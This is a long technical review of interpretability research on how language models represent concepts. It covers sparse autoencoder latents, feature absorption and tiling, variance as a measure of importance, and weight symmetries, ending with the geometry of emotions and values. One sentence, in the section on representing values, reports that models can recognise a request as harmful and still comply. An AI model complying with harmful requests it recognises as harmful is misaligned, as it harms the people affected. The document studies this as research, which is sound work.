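This split seems to reflect the model's predictions as well as its inputs. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent does this much less for another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to how the input is divided into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so after a token with one digit, the next token will probably not start with a digit. Latents in other splits also differ in their predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" and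 "theorem" more likely, while a narrower latent for "the" in writing about machine learning does so for "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with a few latents. If they are right, the number of latents a large dictionary has for a topic would estimate how many features the model has for it. But as the dictionary grew, latents could merge as well as split, so they didn't form a simple tree. This makes it harder to count the latents that descend from one concept.

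### Common concepts get latents first

The best evidence that something like importance can be read from an SAE's dictionary comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. To see which concepts get their own latent, they took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data.

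Frequency predicted the result well. If N is the number of latents that are ever active in a large sample, a concept has an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency of about

f ≈ 1/N

The measured threshold frequency was consistently a little lower than 1/N, where N is the number of active latents in the SAE. The smallest SAE had about 1 million active latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention per million tokens. The largest had only about 12 million, which puts its threshold near one mention per 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by N, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided, rising in an S-shape with the logarithm of frequency. If the threshold stays near 1/N, an SAE would need about a billion active latents to have one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

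A supporter of the importance reading could argue that an SAE that finds concepts in order of frequency also finds them roughly in order of how much they matter to the language model's loss. The loss adds up errors over the whole training text, so errors on a common concept add more to it than equally large errors on a rare one. The many latents for San Francisco would then be distinctions that helped reduce the loss.

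The SAE's loss is also an average over text, which weakens this argument, because the loss would favour common concepts even if the model represented every concept equally well. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of data very similar to the model's own, and they say this leaves it unclear whether the effect depends on the SAE's training data or the model's. Training a new SAE on the same model with different text would help to tell which. If the new text mentioned zinc a hundred times as often, learning latents for zinc would reduce the SAE's loss more, even though the model had not changed.

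An SAE can lack a dedicated latent for a concept the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. They looked only at the five most active latents at the end of a phrase naming the borough, so they could have missed weaker ones. An SAE can also represent a concept by combining broader latents. In the researchers' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A missing latent therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, and it is even weaker evidence about whether the concept matters.

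### Narrow latents that take over from general ones

Even when a general latent exists, it may not respond to every example of its concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", which activated its own latent. They call this feature absorption, because the narrow latent's direction has absorbed part of the general latent's direction.

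The sparsity penalty explains why the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short". The word always starts with S, so a faithful SAE would activate both the "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent, for a penalty of 2λ if their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation for a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't be the cause.

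Gemma still used the information that the general latent missed. The researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and ablated latents one at a time. The latent for "short" had by far the largest effect on the answer. That effect almost disappeared when, before ablating the latent, they removed the part of its direction that matched a probe's direction for "starts with S". So the model relied on "starts with S" for this word, even though the latent with that name did not activate.

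Absorption makes it unclear how many latents represent a concept. We could count one latent for "starts with S", or also count every latent for a particular word that carries some of the same direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it became more common as SAEs got wider or sparser. Ordinary splitting can also look arbitrary. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into a latent for capital L and another for lower-case l, but "starts with N" had not split this way, even though nothing about the task makes L more important than N.

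When a larger dictionary splits a general concept into specific ones, it could lose the concept the model relies on. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model only uses the fact that a punctuation mark is present, the larger dictionary has no single latent for that fact, and its three latents separate types of mark that make no difference here.

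The penalty can also merge specific concepts, as Zhang (2026) shows in *HiPACE*. Suppose that a text activates k kinds of fruit at once, and that each kind has a component of length r in addition to a shared "fruit" direction. Here the penalty is λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. A single latent for fruit costs λ and leaves an error of r² for each kind, or kr² in total. Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

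λ > r²k/(k − 1)

With three kinds of fruit and r = 0.5, the boundary is λ = 0.375. On the same activations, an SAE with λ = 0.3 does better with a separate latent for each kind of fruit, while one with λ = 0.4 does better with a single latent for all three.

### Latents that combine several concepts

A concept can also gain latents because of what it occurs with. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. The penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ, as it did for "short". "Blue" now has three latents instead of one, although the network still has a single direction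 for it. With ten shapes, "blue" could have ten latents. Their number would depend on how many shapes blue things come in and couldn't be used to measure the importance of blue.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the description of that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of a much smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions, so many latents may contain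 something that the parts don't capture.

Some latents in a larger dictionary capture information that a smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones to see whether the reconstruction improved. It usually did when the latent's direction was unlike any in the smaller SAE, as with one for the phrase "make sure". It usually got worse when the latent resembled an existing one, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. The size of a dictionary therefore affects both which concepts it includes and how finely it divides them, and Leask and colleagues found no size that gives a definitive set of concepts or a definitive way to divide them.

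### Curves that use up a dictionary

A curved representation, such as the circle of weekdays or months, can also take up many latents because of the sparsity penalty. The penalty encourages an SAE to spread many latents along the curve, each active over a short stretch, instead of combining a few, a pattern called tiling.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model how tiling could affect a whole dictionary. They treat SAE training as dividing N latents among features, much as the toy networks divided capacity. If feature i has frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is Σᵢ pᵢL(nᵢ). A feature that is either present at full strength or absent needs only one latent. If all features are like this, the N latents go to the N most common features, which fits the results from Claude 3 Sonnet.

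Manifolds change the result because their loss can keep falling as they receive more latents. Two exponents describe the competition:

- α sets how quickly features become rare. The feature with frequency rank i has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α).
- β sets how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on a manifold, which is proportional to n^−β.

When latents are divided optimally among features, one more latent is equally useful on any feature. If every feature is a manifold, this makes nᵢ proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). When β is greater than α, extra latents soon stop being useful on common features, and the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. When β is less than α, γ is greater than 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes, so the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

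Even one manifold can have this effect. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed one latent each, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. We can check this by comparing the value of one more latent in two places. On the manifold, which has n latents, it lowers the loss by p₁βn^−(1+β). Used for a new feature of rank D, it saves p₁D^−1.5. Setting these equal gives

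D = (n^(1+β)/β)^(2/3)

For β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, D is about 2.9 million. Roughly 97 million latents would then represent a single feature, even though doubling their number lowers the loss on that feature by only about 3%. Adding them still lowers the SAE's total loss more than representing the next undiscovered feature would, because that feature is billions of times rarer. A dictionary ten times as large would represent about five times as many features.

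Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as real features vary in strength, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. The researchers think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological case. Heavy tiling should also crowd latents together, but in SAEs for Gemma 2 they found few latents with a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction.

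A milder form of tiling does occur in language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and reconstructed curves for concepts such as years, ages, colours and weekdays from a limited number of latents. The reconstructions kept improving as latents were added, well past the number each curve's dimension would require. Many latents covered overlapping stretches of a curve. For years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which activated on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

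In tests with artificial manifolds, the limit on how many latents could be active at once changed how an SAE represented the same shape. With a limit of about four, a small group of latents could cover a whole manifold. With a lower limit, different latents covered different pieces, and with a higher one, many redundant latents were active at each point. The type of SAE also affected where the boundaries between weekdays fell in Llama.

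The number of latents we count for a concept can depend on how we decide which ones belong to it. Templeton and colleagues found the latents that the San Francisco latent split into by looking for similar directions. But when Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways of recognising latents that belong to the same manifold, using colours, days and temperature, similarity of direction failed to separate the three groups. Measures based on which latents are active together succeeded.

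### Testing whether the model uses a split

The different predictions of the base64 latents suggest that a split can match a distinction the model uses. We could test this more directly by taking a base64 text where the letter latent is active and replacing its contribution with an equally strong one from the digit latent. If digits then became less likely as the next token, the model would be using the difference between the two latents. If nothing changed, the split would reflect only a difference in the input.

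Zhang's interventions come close to such a test. Adding the direction shared by a family, such as fruit, made the model more likely to name the category. Reversing that direction made the model less likely to name it, and random directions had no effect. But directions for individual members of the family had effects comparable to those of the shared direction. Zhang therefore claims a causal role only for the family's subspace as a whole. At least for this output, the experiment gives no reason to describe the concept as many features rather than one.

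It also matters how we compare the effects of two latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define separate measures for whether two latents have similar directions, are active on the same inputs, and have similar effects on the output. When the output depends linearly on the activation, their measure of causal similarity is the product of two numbers:

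causal similarity = overlap in activity × cosine between the effects on the output

Suppose a latent splits into two that point in the same direction but are never active together. Removing either one changes the output in the same way, so their cosine is 1. But their overlap in activity is 0, so their causal similarity, which is the product of the two numbers, is also 0. Someone who looked only at the product might conclude that the model treats the two latents differently. The cosine is the relevant number for judging whether a split affects the model's output.

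The usual scores for SAEs can't replace these tests. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. They also warn that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

### Model, data and dictionary

In the calculation with three variants, the benefit of a split depends on how far apart the variants lie, how common the concept is, and how strongly the SAE's training penalizes active latents. Of these, only the distances are a property of the model. If each variant's own component had a length of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the benefit would fall to about a quarter, the same as if the concept were a quarter as common. A high feature count alone therefore doesn't show whether the model separates the variants widely or the concept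 is common.

The frequency of concepts in the model's training text influences which distinctions the model learns, and their frequency in the SAE's training text determines which of those distinctions are worth a latent. The data also determine which concepts occur together, and so how many latents for combinations like "blue square" could be useful.

The people who train an SAE choose its type, dictionary size and sparsity penalty. Chance also affects which latents it learns, since SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different latents, as Suvorikova and colleagues note. But not every latent is arbitrary. When Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs for two separately trained models, the median latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other. They suggest that some of the poorer matches occur because the SAEs split the same concept in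 different ways.

We could make counts more informative by comparing concepts that are equally common in the SAE's training text, using the same dictionary for both, and averaging over several random starts. Any remaining difference would be better evidence about the model, because it could show that one concept's activations vary in more ways than the other's. But "blue" would still gain latents from the shapes it occurs with, and we would need an intervention to show which of those variations change the model's behavior.

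## Why strongly represented features need not matter more

The number of latents is one measure of how strongly a model represents a concept. A more common one is the share of a layer's variance that the concept explains. Most studies treat this share as importance without comment, but *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines a concept's importance at a layer this way, and its results are a good case for the practice.

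### Auditing a model by its variance

Rane and colleagues want to catch shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer detector relying on band-aids in the photographs instead of the lesions. Their method needs a few hundred examples that people have labelled with the relevant concepts and the outcome the model predicts.

1. Rescale every neuron and every concept to a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of neurons that vary together most, using partial least squares, a relative of PCA. Subtract both and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1%.
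3. Divide each pair's variance among the concepts. The concept with the largest weight in the mix gets credit first, and each later concept gets credit only for what the earlier ones leave unexplained.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs. The remaining variance is unexplained.

An ordinary probe gives a high score to any concept it can read from the activations, including one that merely correlates with the outcome. Step 3 is meant to prevent this.

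Rane and colleagues trained ten models, pasting the outline of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in the training set. Across the ten models, the lens's share of the explained variance in the final prediction scores rose from about 0% to 43%. Among the nine trained with the lens, the accuracy gained from it rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. They also audited the model trained without the lens, using test images in which the lens and melanoma nearly always occurred together. Their method attributed less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers, while a probe's score reached 12%.

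Another model predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The method attributed more of the variance in the model's predictions to sex than to any other concept. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so the original model had relied mostly on sex.

A simulation with artificial images shows that the method measures variance accurately, but it leaves open whether variance measures importance. At the next-to-last layer, the method had an error of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, and the best of seven alternatives had 0.39. But the "ground-truth importance" in this test was itself the share of variance that comes from changing the concept in the program that draws the images.

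The skin-cancer and brain-scan tests avoid this circularity because accuracy is an independent measure. However, their main results come from the model's final prediction scores, where a concept's share of the variance is its share of the variation in the model's answers, so variance explained almost by definition measures how much the model uses the concept. In earlier layers, a concept can explain variance without affecting the prediction. The lens did so even in the clean model, which filtered it out before making a prediction. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers and confirming any suspected shortcut with a separate test.

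### Two features with the same job

A feature can account for little of the variance in a hidden layer even when the model depends on it completely. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 bits, with one output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd (their parity). The remaining bits were noise. The networks learned to compute both features perfectly on new inputs.

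They measured variance in the last layer before the outputs, where the network needs only a weighted sum to produce either answer. According to a later review by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance there and the hard feature about 5%. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature improved.

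The next step in the network makes up for the difference. If a feature is present in half the inputs and its presence shifts the activation by a vector of length d, its variance is d²/4, so a feature with ten times the variance shifts the activation about 3.2 times as far. The weights on the hard feature must therefore be about 3.2 times as large for both readouts to be equally decisive, just as the French and Monday readouts in the opening example had different multipliers.

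Interventions confirmed that the network used both features. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input by adding or subtracting that feature's shift. This changed the answer about the other feature only when the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as the calculation predicts. A researcher who pushed equally far along each direction would therefore conclude that the hard feature matters more, while one who compared the features' variances would conclude that the easy feature does.

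### What a variance ranking leaves out

Low-variance features are easy to lose when researchers simplify activations. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfectly accurate. Its accuracy on the hard feature, parity, was no better than chance until they kept at least four components. In a plot of the top two, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, and parity was not visible.

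Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. A common method, representational similarity analysis, measures how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares the resulting table with another network's. By this measure, a network trained on both the easy and the hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained on hard tasks resembled networks trained on easy tasks more than they resembled each other.

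Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders are likely to have the same bias, because they minimise squared error. We can estimate the effect with the penalty coefficient from the last section, λ = 0.1. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length r to the activation, at right angles to everything else. Activating a latent for it by a small amount f reduces the squared error from r² to (r − f)², a drop of about 2rf, but adds 0.1f to the penalty. Using the latent therefore lowers the total loss only if r is above 0.05. A sparse autoencoder would leave out a feature with a shorter vector, however much the next layer amplified it.

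Variance can still affect behaviour, though. A feature with more variance needs a larger disturbance to reverse it, which may make it more robust to noise. High variance can also make a feature more important to a later model, even if it wasn't more important to the first. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished network's activations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one, which had more variance.

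### Why the easy feature gets more variance

Learning order is one cause, since networks tend to give more variance to the features they learn first. When Lampinen and colleagues introduced the easy feature only after a network had mastered the hard one, the gap in variance narrowed. The easy feature still had more, so learning order can't be the whole explanation.

A second cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, none of which has to give the feature itself a strong signal. Let s be the sum of the four bits, from 0 to 4. Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute its parity exactly:

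parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3)

For s = 3, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, and for s = 4, it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. The table shows that each neuron's average activity depends little on parity when all the bits are random.

| Neuron | Average for odd sums | Average for even sums | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 1.125 | −2 |
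| ReLU(s − 2) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| ReLU(s − 3) | 0 | 0.125 | −2 |

Parity explains only about 1% of the variance in these four neurons, although their weighted sum always gives the correct parity. Most of their activity tracks the sum of the input bits, and the outgoing weights cancel it. If we add a fifth neuron that copies the easy bit, that bit explains 10.1% of the layer's variance and parity explains 0.95%, even though each determines one output.

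Regressing the activations on parity misses the rest of what these neurons do to compute it. Lampinen and colleagues ran a second regression with a separate label for each of the 16 patterns of the four bits, which captures anything the network represents about those bits alone. In the layer above, the patterns would explain 90% of the variance. The trained networks were less extreme. A large gap remained after this correction when a network had learned both features at the same time, but the gap closed when it had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Learning order and the variety of possible codes together seem to explain most of the difference.

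The experimenters could make this correction only because they knew which four bits were relevant. Nobody has a complete list of the inputs to a concept such as irony, so no equivalent correction exists for a language model.

Prevalence has a similar effect. In networks with two easy and two hard features, features present in 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates and so are learned earlier. Some of this gap is arithmetic, as with the rare French texts earlier. If both features shifted the representation by the same distance, the rarer one would still have 36% as much variance.

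If simple features always had the advantage, researchers could allow for it. But the pattern depends on the architecture and the task:

- Convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of an object gave most variance to colour, the easiest of the three. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, gave most to shape, although they also learned colour first.
- In transformers that reported several features in sequence, the features they reported earlier had more variance.
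- Transformers trained on simple English sentences gave much more variance near the output to which noun was the subject than to whether it was singular or plural, probably because the first question has more possible answers.

### Calculating with scrambled numbers

A researcher could still find the hard feature in these networks with a linear readout. That would not work under homomorphic encryption, the extreme case mentioned at the start. A toy cipher of this kind cubes a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. It turns the numbers from 1 to 8 into 1, 8, 27, 31, 26, 18, 13 and 17, which preserves neither their order nor the distances between them.

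The cipher still allows multiplication. The encrypted forms of 2 and 4 are 8 and 31. Their product is 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the encrypted form of 8. Someone could therefore multiply 2 by 4 correctly while working only with encrypted numbers. Real homomorphic schemes also support addition, so they can carry out any calculation built from the two operations. Every intermediate result decrypts to the one the ordinary calculation would have produced.

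Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the slowness of such schemes may be a clue to why real networks use simpler formats.

### Different geometry, same function

Rescaling a neuron can change a network's geometry without changing its function. A single ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a contributes a · ReLU(w·x + b) to the output. Multiplying w and b by 10 and dividing a by 10 makes the neuron's activity ten times as large but leaves its contribution unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. If w·x + b is 3 and a is 2, the activity rises from 3 to 30, and the contribution is 3 × 2 = 6 before and 30 × 0.2 = 6 afterwards. The neuron's variance increases 100-fold, while the network's output stays the same for every input.

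Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study a broad class of such changes in networks with one hidden layer. They prove that these changes affect the hidden activations only through three operations: scaling a neuron's activity, duplicating a neuron, and adding neurons whose effects on the output cancel or are zero.

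Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, A and B. Each has an incoming weight vector (including the bias) of length 1, an outgoing weight of 1 and a variance of 1. The table shows A's share of the layer's variance after each operation. The network's output is the same in every row.

| Change | A's variance | Total variance | A's share | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
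| Scale A up by 10 | 100 | 101 | 99% | 102.01 |
| Replace A with four copies, each with outgoing weight ¼ | 4 | 5 | 80% | 6.25 |
| Add two identical neurons with variance 4 and outgoing weights 1 and −1 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 14 |

Rescaling every neuron to the same variance, as Rane and colleagues do, would reverse the scaling in the second row, but A would still have 80% of the variance in the third row. None of these operations can change variance shares in the output, which is another reason to trust their method more for the output than for hidden layers.

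The differences can be large even in tiny networks. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU neurons to solve XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families that compute different functions and have almost unrelated geometries. The researchers could add neurons to a solution from one family and scale them up until its geometry nearly matched that of a solution from the other, without changing what it computed.

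They also prove that if none of n test inputs lies in the flat space through the others, then for almost any pattern of similarities among those inputs, some network with the original function comes as close to that pattern as desired. Another network with the same function comes as close as desired to the exact opposite pattern. Each needs at most n(n − 1)/2 − 1 extra neurons, or 44 for ten inputs. If the inputs don't meet this condition, some patterns are impossible. For example, any ReLU neuron that is active for inputs of −1 and 1 is also active for 0, so no ReLU network can represent −1 and 1 as similar to each other but unlike 0.

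Every version of the network must keep at least one neuron for each bend (a place where a ReLU switches on or off) in the function. In these networks, the function therefore determines some of what must be represented, but not how strongly it is represented.

### When smaller weights restore the connection

These results describe possible geometries, but training may not produce the strange ones. The unmodified layer has the smallest sum of squared weights (last column of the table), so a preference for small weights would favour it over the other three.

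For a single neuron, let c be the length of the incoming weights and bias, taken together, and a the length of the outgoing weights. Multiplying the first by k and dividing the second by k makes the sum of squares k²c² + a²/k². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so both lengths are √(ca). The product ca, which scaling doesn't change, measures how strongly the neuron contributes to the function. At the minimum, a neuron with four times the contribution of an otherwise identical neuron has twice the activity, and so four times the variance.

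Theiss and colleagues extend this to whole layers. If a network has the smallest possible sum of squared weights for its function and width, neurons that don't affect the output disappear. Copies may remain, but their variances add up to no more than that of the single neuron they replace. Each feature then has a weight in the geometry equal to its contribution to the function. The result holds under these conditions:

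1. The network has one hidden layer, and its activation function scales as ReLU does, so that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.
2. The network minimises the sum of squares of all incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights among the versions that the three operations can reach at its width.
3. The neurons needed for the function's bends can also produce its straight-line part. ReLU(z) equals |z|/2 + z/2, a bend plus a straight line, and a neuron facing the other way gives the same bend with the opposite line. It must be possible to divide each bend's contribution between the two orientations, in shares from 0 to 1, so that the lines add up correctly and the layer has enough neurons.
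4. For the geometry to be unique, the bends must also be independent in a technical sense. For each bend, multiply its vector of outgoing contributions by its incoming direction to form a matrix. No matrix may be a weighted sum of the others.

Simple functions can violate the third condition. A network that outputs its input unchanged can compute x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The two bends cancel and leave a straight line, so the theorem doesn't apply. The tent-shaped function ReLU(1 − |x|) meets the third condition but not the fourth. Three neurons that are each active to the right of their bend can compute it, and so can three that are each active to the left, with the same sum of squared weights. For an input of 2, all three neurons are active in the first version and none in the second. The XOR solutions meet all the conditions, and each has a single minimum-norm geometry at any width.

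Even when the conditions hold, ranking features by activity can give a different order from ranking them by effect. A feature's mean squared activity is proportional to its contribution, but its mean squared effect on the output is proportional to the square of its contribution. For example, two features might have contributions of 1 and 3, and mean squared activities of 4 and 1 if their incoming weights had length 1. In the minimum-norm network, their mean squared activities are 4 and 3, but their mean squared effects on the output are 4 and 9. Theiss and colleagues also analyse a rule that penalises the activities instead of the incoming weights. Under that rule, the mean squared activities would be in the ratio 2 to 3, which matches the order of the effects.

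A larger difficulty is that a "feature" in this theorem is a neuron's response, whereas an auditor usually asks about a property of the input. Consider again the layer of five neurons that computes parity and copies the easy bit. If we balance each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, the layer has the smallest possible sum of squared weights for its function and width, and every neuron has the weight the theorem prescribes. The easy bit then explains about 15 times as much variance as parity, up from about 11 times before. Parity still looks unimportant because it is spread over neurons whose activity mostly cancels.

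### Weight decay and real transformers

Weight decay, which also encourages related words to share directions, creates this preference for small weights during training. A network that minimizes a loss with weight decay must compute its function with the smallest possible weight norm, because a smaller version of the same function would have the same errors and a lower penalty. *PathProx* (2022) proves that the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of every ReLU-type neuron have equal length at such a minimum, for any amount of weight decay above zero.

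*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that even a single ReLU neuron, trained from zero weights without weight decay, can fit its data perfectly and still end up with larger weights than the fit requires.

With weight decay, the balance takes time to develop. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the errors change the squared lengths of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights at the same rate, so only weight decay shrinks any difference between the two. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the difference halves about every 11,500 steps. Adam-type optimisers, which developers commonly use for language models, rescale the update to each weight separately, so the errors can keep creating new differences.

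Weights also end up somewhere different in practice than in theory. Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, analyse idealised training and conclude that weight decay combined with normalization, which rescales activations or weights to a standard size, should lead to a minimum-norm solution. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes a different end state for training in small random batches, in which updates lengthen a neuron's weights and weight decay shortens them until the two effects cancel. The final length therefore depends on both the size of the updates and what the function requires. *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023) notes that the theory of minimum-norm solutions is much less developed for networks with several hidden layers.

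Experiments give little reason to expect weight decay to solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues report that easy features generally kept their advantage when networks were trained with it. This result doesn't contradict Theiss and colleagues, since the networks had more than one hidden layer and had to assemble the hard feature, a property of the input, from several neurons.

Transformers don't meet the conditions exactly. They have many layers, and most recent language models don't use plain ReLU neurons. In the Llama models, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings, and only one of them passes through a curved function first. Multiplying the other reading's weights by 10 and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so the rescaling example works in these models too. The minimum-norm theorem doesn't apply, because multiplying all of a neuron's incoming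 weights by 10 no longer multiplies its activity by 10.

Much of the geometry that researchers study in language models is in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Features can't be rescaled as freely there, because many layers read the same direction and the model divides the whole activation by its overall size before each reading. Enlarging one feature would therefore shrink all the others by an amount that varies from input to input, and no fixed change to the later weights could undo this exactly. Variance in the residual stream is thus less arbitrary than variance in a single hidden layer. It can still be a misleading measure of importance, because training gives features different variance depending on when they are learned, how common they are and how difficult they are, even without an exact rescaling symmetry.

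## From the geometry of concepts to a model's choices

Even a perfect measure of how strongly a layer represents honesty would not show whether honesty counts for or against an option. If the next layer multiplied its honesty reading by −1, the most honest option would become the least attractive, but the honesty feature's variance, vector length and capacity would stay the same. Priority is also relative, since honesty might rank above politeness but below preventing a death in a model's choices.

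### Representing a value without acting on it

Language models learn from text written by people with all kinds of values. To continue a cruel character's speech, a model needs a good representation of cruelty, whether or not it will ever act cruelly itself. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of the evidence on emotion-like states in language models, Williams (2026) compares this to an actor who keeps track of a character's pain to portray it but doesn't feel it.

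A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhao and colleagues (2025) as finding that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A clear harmfulness direction therefore does not guarantee that the model will refuse.

The arrangement of values also doesn't determine their ranking. Schwartz's theory places human values on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as conservation and openness to change, on opposite sides. Two people could agree on this arrangement and still make opposite choices. *Steering Geometry* (2026) derived a vector for each value in language models and found the same pattern, with high cosine similarity between compatible values and low or negative similarity between conflicting ones. But cosine similarity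 is symmetric, so the similarity between tradition and novelty can't show which one a model prioritizes.

### Pleasantness as the leading axis of emotion

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 process 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave 171 vectors. The first principal component of these vectors explained about 27% of their variance. Williams reports that it had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, a dimension psychologists call valence.

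The 27% is a share of the differences among 171 averages, each counted once, not a share of the model's activity in ordinary use. A word list with more words for anger or fewer for joy could change the figure without any change in the model.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-27B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. At layer 31 of 46, chosen in advance to match the relative depth in the original study, the first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings.

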